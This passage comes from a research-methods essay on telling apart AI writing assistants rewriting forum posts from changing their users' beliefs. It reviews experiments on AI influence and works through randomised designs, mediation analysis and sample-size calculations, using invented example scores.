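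Some experiments have tested whether judgments carry over as well as words. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones. Some participants saw a recommendation with each image, supposedly from an AI, that was always wrong about images with 40% dark cells and right about all the others.

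In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 images with these recommendations and then 25 without them, while 99 others worked alone throughout. The table shows how often each group got the 40% images wrong.

| | With recommendations at first | Alone throughout | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First phase | 35% | 6% | 29 points |
| Second phase, no recommendations | 18% | 5% | 13 points |

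A little under half of the difference remained after the recommendations stopped. The participants also tended to repeat the AI's error on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In a third experiment, people made the error 37% of the time with the recommendations and 33% afterwards, a decrease that could be due to chance.

The design is close to what a study of stance would need, because it tests the same people with and without the AI and includes a control group. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, although the phase without recommendations was part of the same experiment. They also point out that participants may have needed time to start paying attention again, so some of the remaining errors may have come from inattention rather than from anything participants had learned.

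The influence can grow with repeated use. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people judge whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer, which was "more sad" about 65% of the time, and could then change their own. "More sad" made up 49.9% of answers before people interacted with the AI. Among the first answers people gave, before seeing the AI's answer for that group, it made up 50.7% in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4% in the last.

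These tasks have correct answers, and a person may reasonably trust an AI that is usually right. It is harder to say what being usually right would mean for an opinion, such as whether to close a street, and people may defend their opinions more firmly than their judgments about cells or faces. For opinions, the closest evidence is still the surveys that people answered after writing with a one-sided assistant. Those surveys didn't cover the next posts people wrote without help.

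### Picking up a tone from other people's posts

Unassisted outcomes are less informative about beliefs if spillover has changed how everyone writes. Suppose reading polite, assisted posts leads residents to think insults look bad on the forum. Everyone's unassisted posts become 3 points milder, although nobody has changed their mind about the street. The assistant then takes another 4.5 points off its users' posts, which brings them to 52.5, as in cases A and B.

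| What changed among the 40 users | Published posts | Unaided posts | Private ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Rewriting only (case A) | 52.5 | 60 | Unchanged |
| Beliefs only (case B) | 52.5 | 52.5 | Less opposed |
| New norm of politeness, plus rewriting | 52.5 | 57 | Unchanged |

A researcher who had only the unaided posts would count the 3 points as a belief effect. Private ratings would let the researcher catch this mistake, because a norm about insults should not affect a number that nobody else sees. But if reading the assisted posts had persuaded residents, their ratings would have changed too, and the belief effect would be real even among residents who had never opened ChatGPT.

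Evidence of spillover in real discussions is limited, and the fall in hostility on r/politics is ambiguous. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment on a purpose-built discussion platform with tools such as AI-suggested comments, warns that introducing AI into a thread can lower the quality of the human conversation that follows. This suggests that AI can affect comments it did not help write, though a drop in quality is not the same as a change in stance.

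Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, come closer to measuring stance by tracking sentiment about companies' shares from June 2022 to December 2024. They used the detector GPTZero to estimate the probability that each post was AI-generated. On r/WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky trades, the sentiment of AI posts strongly predicted the sentiment of the comments that followed. They found no such pattern on Seeking Alpha, a subscription site whose editors review every article, but the sentiment of comments there varied about 10% less in the ten days after AI-generated articles.

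The result for r/WallStreetBets could be spillover, but the excitement may have come first. AI use on the forum was 44% to 55% higher after periods of heavy buying by small investors, when commenters were probably already enthusiastic. Some of the comments may also have been written with AI. A commenter who matches the mood of a post has not necessarily adopted its opinion, and may not keep its tone in later writing.

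Residents who have never used an assistant can help detect spillover, because no assistant has rewritten their posts. If their posts also become 3 points milder while their private ratings stay the same, a new norm is a plausible explanation. But a stricter moderator, rather than AI, could have created that norm. To attribute it to assisted posts, a researcher would have to compare people who read many of them with people who read few, ideally by randomly assigning what each person sees.

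Such people may become hard to find. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which people copy words from their contacts and one well-connected source always uses the same word. The word spread even to people who had no direct contact with the source. The researchers assumed that people copy one another, so their result doesn't measure how often this happens. But if tone spreads in a similar way, a resident who has never read an assisted post could pick up the new politeness from neighbors who have.

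## Which study would separate the two effects?

Posts on a real forum don't show what an assistant's users would now write without help. A researcher who recruits the writers can decide who gets an assistant and later ask them to write without it. A study that did both would measure the rewriting effect and the belief effect in the same people.

### The design, step by step

Each participant first rates the street closure privately from 0 to 100 and writes a post about it without an assistant. The text box blocks pasting, as in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of AI systems that flatter their users. To limit the commitment effect that worried Jakesch's team, the researcher takes this first measurement some weeks before the rest of the study, among questions on other subjects. A random tenth of participants skip it so that the researcher can check whether it makes a difference.

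A random half of the participants then get an ordinary assistant for six weeks, with no hidden instruction to favor a side. The other half write the same number of posts without an assistant, since writing about an issue can itself change a person's opinion. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment on arguing about politics with a chatbot, also gave its comparison group a writing task. It told participants that it was collecting opinions for AI training, so that they would be less likely to guess the real purpose and give the answers the researchers wanted. The two groups should also post on separate boards, or the comparison group may pick up the tone of the assisted posts.

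Whenever someone asks the assistant for help, the platform saves what she typed and what she published. The difference is a first estimate of the rewriting effect, but a draft isn't always what its author would have published alone. Someone who expects the assistant to soften her wording may type more rudely than usual, and someone who types only a one-line request has no draft. The platform should therefore switch the assistant off for a few randomly chosen posts and tell the author before she starts typing.

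After six weeks, everyone rates the closure again and writes another unaided post about it. The researcher then withdraws the assistant and repeats both measurements a month later.

### Which difference measures which effect

The scores below are invented, but the group with the assistant matches the 40 users in the mixed case, where rewriting and changes in belief both contributed to the shift.

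| Average score | Unaided, at the start | Published, at the end | Unaided, at the end | Unaided, a month later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the assistant | 60 | 52.5 | 57 | 58 |
| Without it | 60 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

The rewriting effect is the difference between what the first group published and what its members wrote unaided at the same time, 52.5 − 57 = −4.5. The group's belief effect is the change in its members' unaided posts, 57 − 60 = −3.

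The comparison group shows where that change of −3 came from. Its unaided posts fell by 1 point, perhaps because of the free parking, so the assistant accounts for the other 2:

$$(57-60)-(59-60)=-2$$

A month later, the gap between the groups' unaided posts is 58 − 59 = −1, so half of the assistant's effect on belief has faded.

The private ratings help show whether milder unaided posts reflect a change of opinion or only a borrowed tone.

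### What each design would show in the four cases

The next table shows the results each design would produce on the town forum, assuming a perfect detector and no spillover. The experiment in the last column uses people like the forum's 40 assistant users.

| Case | Corpus average | Author panel (users' change) | Flagged minus unflagged | Unassisted outcome (users, 2024 and 2025) | Randomised access |
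|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewriting | −3 | −7.5 | −7.5 | 60 and 60 | Published posts score 7.5 below unaided ones. Unaided posts don't change. |
| B: belief | −3 | −7.5 | −7.5 | 60 and 52.5 | Published and unaided posts score the same. Unaided posts fall by 7.5, in one group or both. |
| C: composition | −3 | No 2024 posts for the newcomers; 0 for residents who stayed | −7.5 | 52.5 and 52.5 | Published and unaided posts score the same. Unaided posts don't change. |
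| Mixed | −3 | −7.5 | −7.5 | 60 and 57 | Published posts score 4.5 below unaided ones. Unaided posts fall by 3, in one group or both. |

The corpus average and the flagged gap are the same in every row. The panel identifies only case C. Unassisted outcomes from both years distinguish all four cases, but they don't show why anyone's opinion changed. Randomising access to the assistant shows why in case B and the mixed case. Only the group with access changes if the assistant persuaded people, while both groups change if the free parking persuaded them.

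Randomised access can miss the cause of the shift in case C, because the researcher chooses who takes part. The forum's average fell by 3 points and the experiment shows no effect that could explain the fall, which suggests a change in who posts. It could also mean that people who choose to use an assistant respond to it differently from people who are given one in a study. To look directly for a change in who posts, the researcher could include residents who have never posted and count how many start once they have an assistant.

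### Through the text or through the conversation?

In the example, the assistant changed people's beliefs by 2 points. It could have done this by giving them arguments in conversation, or by rewriting their posts, if people came to believe what they had published under their own names. *Mediation analysis* is a method for estimating how much of an effect came through each path.

Let $U(a,m)$ be the score of a person's unaided post at the end, where $a$ is 1 if she had the assistant and $m$ is the amount by which it rewrote her posts. If $M$ is the amount of rewriting she would accept, the assistant's effect on her is

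$$U(1,M)-U(0,0)=\underbrace{[U(1,M)-U(1,0)]}_{\text{through the text}}+\underbrace{[U(1,0)-U(0,0)]}_{\text{through conversation}}$$

$U(1,0)$ is the score a person would have if she discussed the issue with the assistant for six weeks but published only her own wording. If she actually let the assistant rewrite her posts, nobody can observe that score.

The usual way to estimate it assumes *sequential ignorability*, which *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) states in two parts. First, who gets the assistant is unrelated to how they would respond to it, which randomising access guarantees. Second, among people with the same access and the same measured characteristics, the amount of rewriting is unrelated to how their beliefs would respond. This second part requires researchers to have measured everything that affects both the amount of rewriting and people's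 beliefs, which the paper calls an "uncheckable assertion" when nobody randomised the intermediate step.

The second part could easily fail on the forum. Suppose half of the people with the assistant are undecided. The assistant's arguments soften their unaided posts by 4 points, and these people also let it soften their published posts by 8. The other half have firm views, so they aren't persuaded and accept no rewriting. The average effect on belief is 2 points, all of it from conversation. But a researcher who compares the two halves will find that 8 points of rewriting go with 4 points of belief change, and will attribute the whole effect to the rewritten text.

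Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, discusses methods that avoid this assumption by using characteristics measured at the start, such as whether a person was undecided. If the assistant rewrites text more for some kinds of people than for others, a researcher can check whether those people's beliefs also change more. But these methods assume that the direct effect of the conversation is equally strong for each kind of person. In the example, the conversation persuades only the undecided, so these methods would give the same wrong answer. Small also developed a way to test how much a result depends on the direct effect being equally strong.

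### Randomising the kind of help

A more reliable solution is to randomise the kind of help as well. One group gets an assistant that only rewrites finished drafts, one gets an assistant that only discusses the issue, one gets both and one gets neither. Their unaided posts at the end might average:

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No rewriting** | 59 | 58 |
| **Rewriting** | 58.5 | 57 |

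Discussion alone changes belief by −1 and rewriting alone by −0.5. Together they change it by −2, so the remaining −0.5 is an interaction that can't be attributed to either one alone. This could happen if discussion persuades people and they then become more attached to their new view after publishing a polished statement of it.

The researcher has to keep help with wording separate from help with arguments. Autocomplete would be a poor choice for the rewriting group, because the suggestions in *Reactive Writers* gave people both. A rewriting assistant that adds new reasons to a draft has the same problem. Even with good separation, comparing the groups measures the effect of being offered each kind of help, and people using an ordinary assistant may combine the two in different proportions.

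Having each person try every kind of help in turn would be cheaper. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes such a *crossover design* for survey experiments. The design requires that earlier tasks don't affect answers to later ones, and the paper suggests interviewing people weeks apart to make this more plausible. A gap of weeks would not work well here, because the study is looking for lasting effects on belief, and someone the assistant persuaded in March may still be persuaded in April.

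No published study seems to combine all of these steps, but several contain parts of the design. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to having a rewriting-only group. In October 2022, the researchers recruited 1,574 people, paired those who disagreed about American gun laws, and had them chat online. In randomly chosen conversations, GPT-3 offered one partner three ways to rephrase a message. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged the other view as legitimate, and one was more polite. The partner could send any of these, edit one or keep the original.

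The researchers kept both versions of 899 messages that people replaced. The new versions contained more positive emotion, more hedges and more signs of agreement, but the mix of topics did not differ significantly. Participants answered the same questions about gun policy before and after the chat. Their views moved a little in all the conversations, and the researchers found no evidence that the assistant moved them further. So the assistant changed the wording with no detectable effect on belief, as in case A.

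That result may not apply to ordinary assistants, because Argyle and colleagues designed theirs to leave people's positions unchanged. The treatment was also short, since each participant had only one conversation and only 44% were in one that reached its planned length. It is also unclear how often participants accepted the suggestions. The paper reports that they accepted 1,798 of 2,742, or two-thirds, but the number of replaced messages, 899, is exactly half of 1,798. If 899 is the number accepted, the rate was one-third.

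Many experiments on persuasion by chatbots test the effect of discussion alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained it in their own words. After talking with a language model or reading a message from one, they rated their attitude again and explained any change. A small alteration, asking them to state their opinion afresh at the end, would have produced text written without AI help from both before and after. But the researchers assigned the persuasion strategies that the models used.

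Ordinary assistants are harder to study because nobody has told them which way to argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model's average leaning may differ from its position on a particular topic. Researchers who expect a generally liberal model to move people left on climate change could miss a real effect if the model leans right on that issue. They should therefore measure the assistant's position on the street closure, then record the expected direction of the shift before collecting data.

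In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed their opinions with an AI and 198 got feedback on their own writing. The researchers kept the first and final drafts. These were separate studies, so comparing them would not show which kind of help changes beliefs more.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a difference of 3 points between two groups' unaided posts. The number of people needed in each group is

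$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.85\times 25^2}{3^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores, here 25. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a true difference.

Adjusting for each person's score on the unaided post from the start of the study can almost halve this number. Much of the variation in final scores comes from how hostile people already were to the plan, and the adjustment lets the researcher remove that part. If baseline and final scores have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.7, the required number is multiplied by $1-\rho^2=0.51$, which gives about 556 people per group.

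The standard deviation may be higher than 25, and a value of 30 would raise the required number of people per group from 556 to about 800. Dropout would also increase the number of people needed at the start. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 6% of the people admitted to the writing task did not finish it, even though the experiment took only about six minutes. A study lasting more than two months would probably lose far more. If a quarter left, the researcher would have to start with about 740 people per group to finish with 556. If the angriest people were more likely to leave one group than the other, recruiting more people would not fix the resulting bias.

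A bigger problem is that people may ignore their assignment. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 12 of the 55 people with a chatbot refused to generate their essay with it. To preserve the randomisation, the researcher still has to compare everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't. If 78% of one group use an assistant and 30% of the other use ChatGPT on their own, a true effect of 3 points among users becomes a difference of about 1.4 points between the groups. Detecting that difference requires about 2,400 people per group, even with the baseline.

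The assistant's effect on belief could also be smaller than 3 points. Detecting the 2-point effect in the worked example would raise the number of people needed from 556 to about 1,250, before allowing for dropouts or refusals. With four groups, detecting an interaction of a given size takes twice as many people per group as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. One town's forum is far too small, so the study would need a national issue or many towns with similar plans.

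The rewriting effect is much easier to measure, because each person supplies both published and unaided posts. If the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 15 points, about 90 people are enough to detect an average difference of 4.5 points.

### When nothing can be randomised

The councillor has only the posts residents have already written, so she can't run this experiment on them. She can still work out a range for how much of the 3-point fall came from rewriting. That amount is the share of assisted posts $p$ multiplied by the average rewriting effect $r$ on those posts.

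Knowing $p$ alone is almost useless for estimating the effect of rewriting. The 40 assisted posts average 52.5, and without the assistant they could in principle have averaged anything from 0 to 100. Rewriting therefore contributed somewhere between 0.4 × (52.5 − 100) = −19 and 0.4 × (52.5 − 0) = +21.

Calibration, the rewriting of old posts described earlier, narrows this a great deal. It gave a rewriting effect of about −3.9 if residents used the assistant as the researcher did, and about −1.6 if it changed each post only half as much. The contribution is therefore between

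$$0.4\times(-1.6)=-0.64\quad\text{and}\quad 0.4\times(-3.9)=-1.56$$

or 21% to 52% of the fall. The remaining 1.4 to 2.4 points come from belief and composition together. If a panel shows that the same 100 residents posted in both years, they come from belief alone.

The assisted share is uncertain too. The forum's detector flagged 29.2% of posts, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If it catches 70% of assisted posts, the true share is

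$$p=\frac{0.292-0.02}{0.70-0.02}=0.40$$

but if it might catch anything from 60% to 90%, the share could be from 31% to 47%. Combining the lowest share with the weakest rewriting effect, and the highest with the strongest, widens the range to between 16% and 61% of the fall. This keeps the same two values of $r$ throughout, although a different share would also imply a somewhat different average for the assisted posts.

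If rewriting shifts each assisted post by −3.9 points on average, it can explain the whole 3-point fall only if 77% of posts were assisted. If the councillor is sure that the share is well below that, and that the assistant didn't change posts by more than 3.9 points on average, something else must have contributed.

Researchers sometimes have a model rewrite every text in a corpus and treat the resulting change as an upper bound on the effect of AI rewriting. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) did this with abstracts to study the traces that authors' native languages leave in their English. Rewriting all the abstracts weakened these traces by more than they differed between the periods before and after language models. The paper calls this an upper bound on current practice, since not all authors use assistants and those who do probably don't rewrite whole abstracts. When the bound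 is larger than the observed change, rewriting could have caused all of that change.

The estimate may also be too low for a forum, because some residents give the assistant only a one-line request. Röttger and colleagues found larger changes when the assistant had less to work from, so polishing old posts would probably underestimate the effect on those residents' posts. The councillor's researcher should therefore calibrate with several kinds of request, including one-line requests, and take the largest effect as the upper limit. Asking a sample of residents to share their chat logs would show how common each kind is, which could narrow the range considerably.
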